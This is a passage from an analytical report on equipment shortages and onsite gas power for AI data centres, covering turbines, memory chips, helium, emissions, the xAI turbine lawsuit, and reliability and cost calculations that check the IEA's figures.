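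GE Vernova seems to have become more confident. In September its chief executive said it was accelerating its additions of gas turbine capacity by 50% this year, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*. The 50% appears to refer to the capacity being added, not total output. The company's backlog had reached $197 billion after the third quarter, up 96% from a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд на фоне роста продаж газовых* (2026), which names data centres as the main cause. That sum covers the whole company, including grid equipment and maintenance contracts, so it can't be converted into gigawatts of turbines.

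### Engines, small turbines and fuel cells

A developer who can't get a large turbine can buy many smaller machines instead. Reciprocating engines burn gas to push pistons, and makers such as Finland's Wärtsilä already build them for ships and power plants. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted from aircraft engines, and fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. A 1 GW site would need a hundred 10 MW engines, plus spares, but could avoid the five-year wait for a large turbine.

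Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argued in June 2026 that getting round the limits on GE Vernova's and Siemens Energy's output had "proved far easier than many had feared", and pointed to the success of Bloom Energy, Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä. If they are right, the IEA's five-year figure applies to one kind of machine and overstates the delay for developers willing to use another.

There is good evidence that developers are switching, since Martos also found them turning to engines and smaller turbines to skip the queue. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the market for onsite power equipment at US data centres will pass 50 GW a year by 2029, but it is less clear that the new suppliers can deliver on that scale. If Caterpillar's planned increase is on top of its 2022 peak, it will build about 4 GW of turbines a year by 2030. Adding 2 GW each from Bloom and Boom gives about 8 GW, less than a sixth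 of that market. Engine makers would have to supply much of the rest, along with the large turbine makers whose order books are already full.

Orders and sales also come before working power plants. The IEA's satellite tracking of onsite gas projects found no growth in completed capacity between February 2025 and February 2026. By August, Martos counted 16.9 GW under construction for US data centres, but builders can clear land and pour concrete long before the generators arrive. Developers have found other suppliers, as SemiAnalysis says, but the evidence doesn't yet show that those suppliers have delivered enough machines to end the shortage. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of this market to investors and predicted these suppliers' rise early, so it has a stake in the prediction coming true.

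Small generators could also become scarce. Caterpillar and Bloom sell to other customers too, and their lead times will grow if every developer who gives up on a large turbine turns to the same few makers.

### Transformers

The shortage of transformers is less severe than that of turbines but harder to avoid. A developer can replace a turbine with engines or do without onsite generation, but will still need transformers. These should arrive well before a large turbine does, but at a plant with engines they could easily be the last equipment to arrive.

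Transformers also account for some of the wait for a grid connection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a utility that says it can supply 500 MW in 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because it can't get the main transformers or high-voltage circuit breakers sooner. They say all data centre operators have had this experience, which is surely an exaggeration. They add that in many cases the utility pays no penalty for being late, even when the developer has committed more than a billion dollars.

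Turbine manufacturers also make much of this equipment. Spencer and colleagues report that Siemens Energy has increased its transformer manufacturing capacity by 20% and has a €42 billion backlog for grid equipment. GE Vernova's electrification backlog grew by 30% in a year. The company has also bought full control of Prolec GE, a transformer maker, though the purchase doesn't by itself increase transformer production.

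Manufacturers face less risk in expanding transformer production than turbine production. Whether or not the AI boom continues, grids need transformers to connect new homes, factories, wind farms and solar farms, and to replace old units. But there is much less evidence on transformers than on turbines. The IEA gives one average for a product that ranges from units serving a single building to custom-built machines weighing hundreds of tonnes. It also doesn't break down orders by buyer, so readers can't estimate the data-centre share as they can for turbines.

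### Memory chips

Data centres can also be short of computers. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data can move quickly between them. In 2025 the main limit on the supply of AI chips was advanced packaging, but since late that year it has been memory.

The leading AI systems each had less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures that the IEA cites. Each gigabyte takes up three times as much of a factory's silicon wafers as a gigabyte of conventional memory. The 1,000 gigabytes in one system will therefore use the wafer capacity of 3,000 gigabytes of conventional memory, enough for almost 190 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

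The memory chip shortage developed suddenly. Prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks' by late 2025. These figures are stronger evidence of a shortage than order books, because they reflect prices buyers paid and chips that left warehouses.

Memory supply limits new AI servers to about 25 GW a year, according to industry analysts cited by Spencer and colleagues. This is close to the growth in the IEA's central projection, so a much faster expansion before 2028 would need more memory than those analysts expect. Powering all 25 GW with gas turbines would take only about half of what the leading makers can build in a year; turbines are scarce because many other customers want them too.

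The 25 GW ceiling is best read as a rough limit under current plans. Memory makers could raise it by switching more of their factories from conventional to high-bandwidth memory, though this would make phones and laptops more expensive. Chip designers could also raise it by using less memory per unit of power.

The memory shortage has probably not eased much since April. A new chip factory takes about two years to open, so one started when stocks fell to three weeks would open in late 2027. The IEA expected the shortage to last at least until then. A sharp fall in AI spending would end it sooner.

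### Helium from Qatar

Chip factories also need helium. They use it to cool equipment because it conducts heat very well, and to keep the process clean because it doesn't react with other chemicals. According to the IEA, nothing else can match it for making high-performance AI chips.

Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants at Ras Laffan in early 2026. Its state producer declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control kept it from meeting its contracts. The partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz then held up shipments. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips, had been getting more than half of their helium from the Gulf.

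The IEA reports both a cut of around 14% in annual helium exports and a temporary loss equal to about a third of world production. These figures are compatible if the first describes lasting damage and the second describes the period when almost nothing could leave Qatar. The lasting loss would then be 14% of a third, or just under 5% of world supply, which would raise prices but probably not close chip factories.

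Chipmakers got through the first weeks of the helium shortage by using their stocks and buying from other suppliers. The IEA didn't estimate how much the shortage would reduce server production, and its account stops in spring, so it is uncertain whether the shortage has eased since April. It could end faster than the memory shortage, because repairing plants and reopening shipping lanes would restore supply without new factories. If it lasted, it would make the memory shortage worse, because memory factories use helium.

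### Energy shares and AI shares

Investors expect some energy companies to benefit more than others from AI. Between December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and January 2026, the value of US utilities in areas with many data centres rose by about 38%, compared with 17% for other US utilities. Both groups rose less than the S&P 500 index of large American companies, which gained more than 70%. The makers of large turbines and grid equipment did far better, and some groups of energy companies gained more in percentage terms than AI companies.

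A rise over three years could have many causes, so Spencer and colleagues tested whether energy shares had begun to move more closely with AI shares from day to day. They compared daily price changes in two periods, January 2018 to November 2022 and December 2022 to January 2026. The method is a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors constant. In simplified form, it is

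energy return = a + b × AI return + c × (AI return after ChatGPT's release) + other factors.

Here *b* measures how closely the two moved together before ChatGPT, and *c* measures how much that link has changed since. If *c* is 0.5 for a group of companies, then on a day when AI shares rise by 2%, that group's shares would tend to rise by one percentage point more than they would have before ChatGPT. The other factors include general market variables and two American laws that changed support for clean energy, the Inflation Reduction Act and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

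The IEA found that the link between energy companies' share prices and AI strengthened most for US nuclear companies and for makers of gas turbines and grid equipment. It also mentions some energy start-ups. For most kinds of energy company, including US utilities, it found no statistically significant change. This pattern fits the evidence from order books, since the companies whose shares now follow AI sell things that data centre developers are trying to buy.

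Only 4% to 23% of turbine orders in 2025 had a visible link to data centres, which seems too little to explain why turbine makers' shares move with AI shares. One explanation is that when factories are full, even modest extra demand raises the price of every turbine. Another is that investors expect data centres to buy far more turbines in future. Or the same investors may buy and sell AI and turbine shares together, regardless of turbine orders. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations.

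Comparing the periods before and after ChatGPT's release also cannot show that AI caused the change, because the later period brought wider electrification and a general shortage of power equipment too. The IEA acknowledges that it couldn't control for every influence on market sentiment. The earlier period is also hard to interpret for turbine makers, because Siemens Energy has been listed separately only since 2020 and GE Vernova only since 2024. For much of that period, their turbine businesses were small parts of large conglomerates, whose share prices also reflected their jet engine, train and medical scanner businesses.

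The closer link matters for supply even if its cause is unclear. A company can raise money for new factories more cheaply when its share price is high. If AI shares crashed, turbine makers' shares could fall too, making it harder for them to pay for expansion even if utilities around the world still wanted their turbines.

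## Satellite images and project lists of onsite gas plants

Estimates of the gas-fired capacity that American developers have announced to power data centres range from 115 to 189 GW. Even the lower figure is about two years' output from the world's leading turbine makers. By autumn 2026 only about 5 GW was running. Project lists and satellite images are the main evidence on how much of the rest will start running.

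### Forms of onsite power

Onsite plants differ in how much they rely on the grid. With *sole supply*, the data centre has no grid connection, so its own plant has to follow every change in demand and cover every breakdown. *Bridge power* does the same until the data centre is connected to the grid. In a *hybrid*, the data centre uses both the grid and its own plant for the long term. It might take 300 MW from the grid and generate the rest, or run its generators only when the grid is short of power. Spencer and colleagues add a related arrangement, in which a developer builds next to a power plant already connected to the grid.

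A site can start with its own gas plant and connect to the grid later. In Virginia, the local utility told Vantage Data Centers that a connection would take many years, so the company trucked in eight gas turbines. They have supplied all the site's power since September 2025, according to *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* by Cleanview, a research firm that tracks American energy projects. Vantage still plans to connect eventually. Amazon's planned campus in Pecos County, Texas, would start with no grid connection and 35 turbines producing up to 7.65 GW. Amazon told Thomas (2026), in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*, that it had designed the plant to connect to the grid later.

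Such plans make it hard to say how many data centres are off the grid. In June, Cleanview counted four completed data centres with their own power. A month later, Latitude Media reported that developers had built only one off-grid facility and that BloombergNEF expected most data centres to have grid connections.

### What the satellite images show

The IEA used Global Energy Monitor's project list, which had more than 75 GW of onsite gas capacity in development or under construction. It could track 63 of the plants by satellite, with a combined capacity of 50 GW, and sorted them by how far construction had visibly progressed in February 2025 and again a year later. The percentages below come from Spencer and colleagues, and the gigawatt figures apply those percentages to the 50 GW total.

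| Visible stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-construction | nearly 90% (about 44 GW) | 75% (37.5 GW) |
| Site preparation | 1% (0.5 GW) | 10% (5 GW) |
| Visible structures | 6% (3 GW) | 11% (5.5 GW) |
| Completed or nearly so | 5% (2.5 GW) | 5% (2.5 GW) |

Capacity with building work in progress tripled in a year, from 3.5 GW to 10.5 GW. The IEA's claim that about a fifth of projects have started land clearing or construction is based on the 10.5 GW, which is 21% of the 50 GW it could track. The share of the whole pipeline is probably lower, because the projects it couldn't track are likely to be less advanced. If work had started on none of those projects, the share would be 14%.

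Completed capacity did not rise in the year after February 2025, even though plants with 3 GW of capacity already had visible structures at the start. This suggests that the last stages of building are slow, but some onsite plants did start up during that year, including Vantage's and a much larger one in Mississippi that serves the AI company xAI. The IEA's sample may have left them out, or the removal of turbines elsewhere may have offset them. The method looks for cleared land and new buildings, so it suits permanent plants better than turbines on trailers, which need little construction.

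Satellite images are most useful for checking what developers claim. Fermi America, a developer in Texas, says on its website that its Project Matador is under construction, but Cleanview found no noticeable building work in images covering several months. The images didn't show why, but Cleanview's explanation is that Fermi had not signed a tenant and so couldn't raise the money to build. Ordinary photographs also can't show whether a turbine has a permit, a gas supply or a working connection to the servers.

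### Why the totals differ

The main published counts of onsite gas plants for data centres range from 47 GW to 189 GW. Much of the difference comes from dates and definitions.

| Count | Area | Planned | Under construction | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and colleagues, April 2026 | World | about 97 GW | 5.6 GW (6%) | – |
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | World | 114 GW | 7.5 GW (7%) | 2 GW |
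| Martos, August 2026 | US | 189 GW | 16.9 GW (9%) | – |
| Cleanview, autumn 2026 | US | 115 GW | 15.8 GW (14%) | 4.9 GW |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | World | 181 GW (165 GW in the US) | – | – |

The IEA alone gives several totals. Its 97 GW consists of 5.6 GW under construction, more than 70 GW in development and 21 GW that developers had only proposed. Leaving out the proposals gives the "more than 75 GW" that the satellite study is based on. Elsewhere, Spencer and colleagues use newer data from the same source and report over 100 GW, about 13 GW of it outside the United States. In June, Kauf presented Spencer and colleagues' findings with a slide that gave only 47 GW for the American pipeline. Every other count was rising, so this lower figure probably reflects a narrower definition or older data rather than an update.

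The total depends heavily on the date of the count because developers announce projects so quickly. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, from early 2026, counted 56 GW at 46 data centres. By June, Cleanview's total was about 90 GW, 92% of which developers had announced since the start of 2025. The August total was 97 GW, roughly the generating capacity of Mexico, according to New Vision's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). By October it had passed 115 GW, according to a 24 November MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026).

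BloombergNEF's total grew similarly, from 114 GW in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) to 181 GW eight months later.

Martos counted 189 GW in the United States in August, including 77 GW in Texas, while Cleanview counted 115 GW two months later. The difference is probably due to what each counts, since the dates can't explain it. Martos includes any gas plant that a developer intends to power data centres directly, from the first announcement onwards. Cleanview ties each plant to a particular data centre campus and looks for permits and equipment details. BloombergNEF's figure covers gas plants proposed alongside data centres of all kinds, at every stage, and is not a forecast, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

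Many of these plants exist only as announcements. BloombergNEF's US list had 124 GW in July, but only 56% of that capacity had a target start date (*Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook*, 2026). Sheldon Kimber, who runs Intersect, a power developer owned by Google, said the pipeline was crowded "largely with trash". As a competitor, Kimber may be biased against these developers, but also sees many of their proposals.

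Martos and Cleanview agree much more closely on how much capacity is under construction, which is about a tenth of BloombergNEF's American total. The match may be partly luck. Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that Cleanview's figure had roughly quadrupled since June, so it was only about 4 GW then. Cleanview checks its projects against satellite images, so it may count them as under construction later than Global Energy Monitor does.

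Construction has sped up since the IEA's report. In June, Cleanview expected about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026, but 4.9 GW was running by November. Running plants and those under construction total 20.7 GW in the United States, which is within the 15 to 27 GW that the IEA projects for the whole world in 2030. Not all the plants under construction will open on time, but the IEA's description of a pipeline with no growth in completed plants is out of date.

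Equipment orders suggest that more will follow. In September, SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of firm orders. It also reported that OpenAI was about to open an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. The engines have a combined capacity of over 2.1 GW, while the computers need 1.4 GW, which leaves spare capacity for cooling and breakdowns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, plans over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation at its main Texas campus.

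### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-known onsite plant belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee. Spencer and colleagues describe the site without naming the company. More than 400 MW of gas turbines supplied it in 2024 and 2025. The company scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of backup batteries came online.

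Bridge power worked more or less as intended, at least at one site. The turbines let xAI train models before the grid was ready, and the company used fewer of them afterwards. But the grid connection had less than half the capacity of the original turbines, and xAI then built Colossus 2 nearby, with turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By June 2026 the two sites had nearly 60 turbines totalling 1.5 GW, according to Cleanview.

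xAI ran some of its turbines without air permits, and Latitude Media gives this as part of the reason that Colossus 2 opened in record time. On 14 April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act. They allege that the companies installed and ran 27 turbines at Southaven between August and December 2025 without the required permits or the best available pollution controls, as Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, explains. According to allegations in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, the plant emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

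The Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case on constitutional grounds, arguing against the right of private citizens to enforce the law through such lawsuits. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

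On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. xAI had argued, among other things, that the turbines were "mobile sources", a category that normally covers vehicles. Brown held that they were not mobile sources under Mississippi's clean-air plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not settle whether xAI broke the law.

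The mobile-source question matters to other developers because a turbine on a trailer is one of the quickest ways to power a data centre. If the NAACP wins, developers in Mississippi will need a permit before switching one on, and courts in other states may take note of the ruling. Getting a permit can take longer than getting the turbine delivered. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. Seven of the nine stages of its $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft depend on that plant starting in 2026.

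### Breakdowns, skilled workers and gas supply

Data centre companies have little experience of running power plants. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*, published in October, reports that established power companies and engineering contractors are getting more and more calls from developers whose turbines have failed and who have no in-house maintenance staff.

Several failures have become public. Turbines cracked at small projects in the United Kingdom and at xAI's Memphis campus. xAI has installed Tesla batteries in Memphis to absorb sudden swings in demand. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe had problems with backup turbines and cooling equipment. Vantage's onsite plant in Virginia had a "critical power failure" in the summer, and the data centre ran on diesel generators for almost 24 hours. Power developers blame many of these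 problems on AI servers, whose power demand can change by megawatts within milliseconds.

These cases are examples of what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because journalists hear about plants that fail and seldom about plants that run for a year without trouble. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that gas plants typically spend a third or more of the year out of service, whereas the figure is 5% to 15% in the operating data the IEA used. The rate at data centres could be higher than the IEA's figure if inexperienced owners do the maintenance.

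Skilled workers are scarce as well. Tim Hade of Voltus, a company that pays customers to adjust their electricity use, said too few people can do the complex electrical work that a large independent power system needs. Jon Parella, who runs the battery maker TerraFlow Energy, pointed to a shortage of mechanics who can service gas engines. Both work for companies that offer alternatives to gas plants, but the repair calls reported by Latitude Media support their claims.

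An onsite gas plant avoids the queue for power lines, but it also makes the data centre dependent on gas pipelines. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied a 2.45 GW plant at another Stargate site, and Cleanview concluded from satellite images that the project would probably miss its 2027 opening date.

Anthropic described the same dependence to investors in its October filing for a public share offering, which lists fuel price shocks and pipeline constraints among the risks of onsite gas, according to Latitude Media. Anthropic also warns there that clean energy "may not be available in the quantities or on the timelines we require". The filing shows that a major buyer now thinks it has to disclose the fuel supply of onsite plants as a risk. It isn't evidence that Anthropic expects a shortage, because companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, partly to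 protect themselves from lawsuits. Households share the price risk, since about 60% of American homes use gas for heating and cooking.

### Emissions

Most onsite plants will burn more gas per unit of electricity than a modern utility plant. Grist explains that combined-cycle plants, the most efficient kind, use the heat of their exhaust to drive a second turbine. Many developers are instead buying engines and small turbines, which let much of the heat escape.

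BloombergNEF estimates that all the announced American plants would emit 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. That is 152 million tonnes more than grid power would emit for the same amount of electricity, according to Newsroom America. BloombergNEF puts the increase at 10% of the American power industry's emissions in 2025.

An earlier estimate of 20% agrees closely with the 10% estimate. The 20% covers everything the plants would emit, while the 10% subtracts what the grid would have emitted anyway. The earlier estimate, in Day and Chediak's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026), used BloombergNEF's August list of 126 GW. Business Report's *Data centers need power now. Natural gas is filling the gap* gives the underlying figure as 318 million tonnes from 99 plants. If that is 20% of the industry's emissions, the total is about 1,590 million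 tonnes, and the later estimate's 152 million tonnes is just under 10% of it.

Which figure to use depends on what would have happened without the onsite plant. If the data centre would have opened at the same time on grid power, the smaller figure is right. If it would have waited five years for a connection, the larger figure is closer for those five years, unless the company would have done the same computing elsewhere.

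Both figures also assume that developers will build everything they have announced, which is very unlikely. Plants that are running or under construction come to 20.7 GW, an eighth of BloombergNEF's American total. They would emit about 43 million tonnes a year on the same assumptions, or just under 3% of the power industry's emissions.

The numbers in permits are even higher. Texas has allowed Amazon's Pecos County plant to emit 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, which Thomas notes would make it the country's largest single source. At a constant 7.65 GW, the plant would generate 67 TWh a year, so the permit allows about half a ton per megawatt-hour. That rate is typical of a simple gas turbine, so the limit appears to be based on all 35 turbines running at full power all year, and the plant would emit less if some were kept as spares.

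### Whether bridge plants will close

Developers often present onsite gas as temporary, but BloombergNEF warns that many of the plants may keep running after the grid connection arrives. The risk is greatest where the developer owns the plant, because once it has paid for the turbines, running them costs little more than the fuel. The IEA assumes that gas costs $4 per million British thermal units and that a turbine turns 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, which works out to about $34 of fuel per megawatt-hour. Large industrial customers in the cheapest American states pay about $60 per megawatt-hour for grid electricity. So even if an onsite plant is expensive overall, keeping it running can be cheaper than switching to grid power.

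A developer that rents its turbines has more reason to stop using them, because returning them saves the rent. It may also have to stop if neighbours or regulators object to the noise and pollution. xAI's plant in Memphis is the clearest example so far of a company cutting back its turbines once grid power arrived, but xAI did not close the plant.

Many owners don't intend to close their plants. Spencer and colleagues expect developers to keep bridge plants as backup or use them to support the grid when demand is high. A plant that runs for 100 hours a year burns little gas, so keeping it need not mean high emissions. But a promise to connect to the grid doesn't limit how many hours a plant runs.

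It is uncertain whether the largest sites will connect to the grid. At full output, Amazon's Pecos County plant would produce power equal to 9% of Texas's record peak demand, and the company has said only that the campus will move to grid service as connection timelines allow. Other developers have not planned for a connection. The gas company Energy Transfer and the start-up CloudBurst want to build a plant near New Braunfels, Texas, that would serve only their data centre and possibly others nearby. Floodlight's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* predicts that projects like this will sustain demand for gas for a generation.

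## Calculations of what reliable onsite gas power costs

At American gas prices, fuel is less than half the cost of power from an onsite gas plant. Most of the rest pays for turbines, including some that stand idle until another breaks down. Spencer and colleagues calculate that a 1 GW data centre in an advanced economy needs about 1.3 to 1.7 GW of onsite turbines, or more, to match the grid's reliability. The extra 30% to 70% is called the *overbuild*.

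Its size depends mainly on the turbines' *availability*, the share of the year in which a turbine can run. Breakdowns and planned maintenance reduce availability. The IEA's figures of 85% to 95% mean a turbine is out of service for 18 to 55 days a year.

### How many turbines a 1 GW data centre needs

Suppose the plant uses 50 MW turbines, so 20 must run to supply 1 GW. If the developer bought exactly 20, each with 95% availability, all of them would be working only 36% of the time (0.95^20), and the data centre would be short of power for the rest.

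With spare turbines, the question is how often fewer than 20 work. If each turbine fails independently of the others, the number working follows the binomial distribution. For *N* turbines with availability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* are working is

C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* turbines out of *N*. Adding up the chances for every *k* from 0 to 19 gives the share of the year in which the plant falls short. Multiplying that by 8,760 gives the hours.

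| Availability | Turbines | Capacity | Time short of full power each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 1.25 GW | 11 hours |
| 95% | 26 | 1.30 GW | 2 hours |
| 95% | 27 | 1.35 GW | 20 minutes |
| 95% | 28 | 1.40 GW | 3 minutes |
| 85% | 31 | 1.55 GW | 10 hours |
| 85% | 34 | 1.70 GW | 25 minutes |
| 85% | 36 | 1.80 GW | 2.5 minutes |

This calculation reproduces the IEA's range of 1.3 to 1.7 GW well. The low end matches 26 turbines with 95% availability, and the high end matches 34 turbines with 85% availability.

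For comparison, customers on the weaker grids in advanced economies lose power for 5 to 10 hours a year, and those on the best grids for only a few minutes. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) puts the American grid's average uptime at 99.93%, or about six hours of outages a year. Data centres typically aim for 99.999% to 99.9999%, which allows between five minutes and half a minute of outages a year. Those on the grid reach this with batteries and diesel generators. An onsite plant could do the same, or it could rely on turbines alone, but it would then need 28 or 29 turbines at 95% availability.

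The calculation understates the plant's reliability because it assumes that the data centre always draws its full 1 GW and that maintenance happens at random. A sensible operator would service one turbine at a time, in months when demand for cooling is low.

### Turbine size and reserve

Small turbines need less reserve because each failure removes less of the data centre's supply. Losing one 50 MW turbine removes 5%, while losing one 200 MW turbine removes 20%. The share of generators out of service is also more predictable in a large fleet. With thousands of tiny generators at 95% availability, close to 5% would be out of service at any moment, so an overbuild of little more than 5% would be enough.

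The same binomial calculation shows how much capacity a site needs with each size of turbine to be as reliable as the average American grid. The capital costs below use the IEA's prices, which fall from $2,500 per kilowatt for a 50 MW turbine to $1,450 for a 300 MW one.

| Turbine size | Turbines needed at 95% availability | Capacity | Capital cost | Capacity needed at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
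| 50 MW | 26 | 1.3 GW | $3.3 billion | 1.6 GW |
| 100 MW | 14 | 1.4 GW | $2.8 billion | 1.8 GW |
| 200 MW | 8 | 1.6 GW | $2.6 billion | 2.2 GW |
| 300 MW | 7 | 2.1 GW | $3.0 billion | 2.7 GW |

The plant with the least reserve is therefore the most expensive of the four at 95% availability. A plant with 50 MW turbines needs 0.3 GW less capacity than one with 200 MW turbines but costs about $600 million more in total. Developers who choose small machines are probably paying for earlier delivery rather than to reduce spare capacity.

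Some real designs are close to these estimates. Pandey and colleagues describe a 200 MW data centre that could run on 26 engines of 11 MW each, an overbuild of 43%, or on nine 30 MW turbines, an overbuild of 35%. Either plant could lose one machine to a breakdown while another was being serviced. Williams, a gas company, is building a plant for Meta in Ohio with 306 MW of turbines and engines to supply 200 MW, an overbuild of 53%. Its 30 machines are of four different types, which suggests that Williams bought whatever it could get quickly.

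Published overbuild figures don't all measure the same thing. The 2025 plan for OpenAI's Shackelford County campus had 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computers, or 64% more, but most of the difference is for cooling on the hottest days. Pandey and colleagues put the part that covers breakdowns at only 10% to 17%, which is plausible for a fleet of more than 500 small engines. The IEA measures its 30% to 70% overbuild against the whole site's demand, including cooling, so the 64% isn't evidence for it.

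### Failures that affect every turbine

The binomial calculation only works if turbines fail independently. Spencer and colleagues point out that relying on a single gas pipeline breaks this assumption. If the pipeline delivers gas 99.9% of the time, it fails for about nine hours a year. A plant with 27 turbines would then be short of power for about nine hours a year instead of 20 minutes, and adding more turbines wouldn't help.

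The remedy is another source of fuel. Spencer and colleagues suggest turbines that can also burn liquid fuel stored on site, or separate diesel generators. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, add a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas and spare compressors to maintain pressure. The risk also depends on the contract, because a pipeline company can cut off a customer with an "interruptible" contract when gas is scarce. A cut-off would probably affect every turbine on the site at once.

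Hot weather also affects all the turbines at once, because they produce less power when the air is warm. In the American Southwest, the example 200 MW site would need 10 or 11 turbines instead of nine. Identical machines can also share a design fault, and rapid swings in the computers' demand strain all of them together. These risks make the binomial result too optimistic, but nobody has published enough operating data from onsite plants to tell whether these risks outweigh the benefits of careful maintenance.

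### From turbines to a price per megawatt-hour

The *levelised cost of electricity* is the average cost per megawatt-hour once building, running and fuelling a plant are spread over its output. If output and running costs are the same every year, it is

levelised cost = (capital cost × R + yearly upkeep) ÷ yearly output + fuel cost per megawatt-hour.

*R* is the capital recovery factor, the share of the original cost that the plant must earn each year to repay its investors with a return. For a return *r* and a life of *n* years,

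R = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

Spencer and colleagues assume a 7% return and upkeep of $20 per kilowatt a year. They also assume a load factor of 70%, so a 1 GW data centre uses 6.13 million megawatt-hours a year. Taking 26 turbines of 50 MW and a life of 25 years, the calculation goes as follows:

- The turbines cost 1.3 million kW × $2,500 = $3.25 billion.
- At 7% over 25 years, R is 0.0858, so the yearly capital charge is $279 million.
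- Upkeep adds $26 million, for a total of $305 million a year, or about $50 per megawatt-hour.
- A turbine that is 40% efficient needs 8.53 million British thermal units (MBtu) of gas to make one megawatt-hour. At $4 per MBtu, that costs $34.

The total is $84 per megawatt-hour. With 85% availability and 31 turbines, it rises to $93. Unreliable turbines add about a tenth to the cost because the developer has to buy more of them but doesn't burn more gas.

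Other inputs matter as much. If the data centre ran at 90% of its peak on average instead of 70%, the $84 would fall to $73, since the same turbines would produce more electricity. In December 2025 Pandey and colleagues put the full cost of turbines adapted from jet engines at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt. Using the middle of that range would lower the $84 to about $72. But prices have been rising. *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that the IEA gave "soaring" turbine prices as one reason American investment in gas power tripled in 2025.

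The 40% efficiency may be too high for this kind of plant. If all 26 turbines shared the average demand of 700 MW, each would run at 54% of its capacity, and turbines are less efficient at part load. The operator could switch some off and run the rest at higher load, but a jet-derived turbine takes 5 to 10 minutes to start from cold, so batteries would have to supply the missing power if a running turbine failed.

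### The missing plant lifetime

In the IEA report, Spencer and colleagues put the levelised cost at about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour for turbines with 85% availability, roughly twice what their inputs give if the capital cost is spread over 25 years. They list the efficiency, return, load factor, upkeep and turbine prices they used, but not the number of years over which they spread the capital cost.

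A life of about five years would explain the difference.

| Plant | 25-year life | Five-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 26 turbines, 95% availability | $84/MWh | $168/MWh |
| 31 turbines, 85% availability | $93/MWh | $193/MWh |
| 36 turbines, 85% availability | $103/MWh | $219/MWh |

The IEA's European figures also suggest that it assumed a short plant life. It puts the cost at $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour, with gas at about $12 per MBtu. Fuel at that price costs $102 per megawatt-hour, which leaves $88 to $198 for turbines and upkeep. Over a 25-year life, turbines and upkeep for the plants in the table would cost only $50 to $69 per megawatt-hour.

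The figure of five years is an inference. A required return of about 24% over 25 years would have a similar effect, though it would contradict the 7% the IEA states. Or the IEA may have included something it didn't list, such as backup generators. Whatever the explanation, its headline costs depend on an unstated assumption that roughly doubles them.

A five-year life could be reasonable for bridge power, which has just a few years to earn back its cost, but it is far too short for a plant meant to run permanently. Even after bridge use, the turbines would have some resale value. Holbrook and colleagues describe an emerging second-hand market in which a place in the delivery queue has sold at a premium to the factory price. If the 31 turbines kept half their value after five years, the cost would fall from $193 to about $138 per megawatt-hour.

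Other estimates are lower than the IEA's. Onsite power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour in the United States, according to Rabobank's *Data centers are building a parallel energy system in the US*. Gas Outlook (2026) reports that the financial firm Lazard puts new combined-cycle plants at $51 to $129, averaging $90, up from $78 in 2025. Combined-cycle plants burn less gas than the IEA's turbines, and Lazard's estimate doesn't include the spare capacity a data centre needs. Onsite power should therefore cost somewhat more, but would reach $220 only in unusual circumstances.

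### Grid prices and the 2026 gas shock

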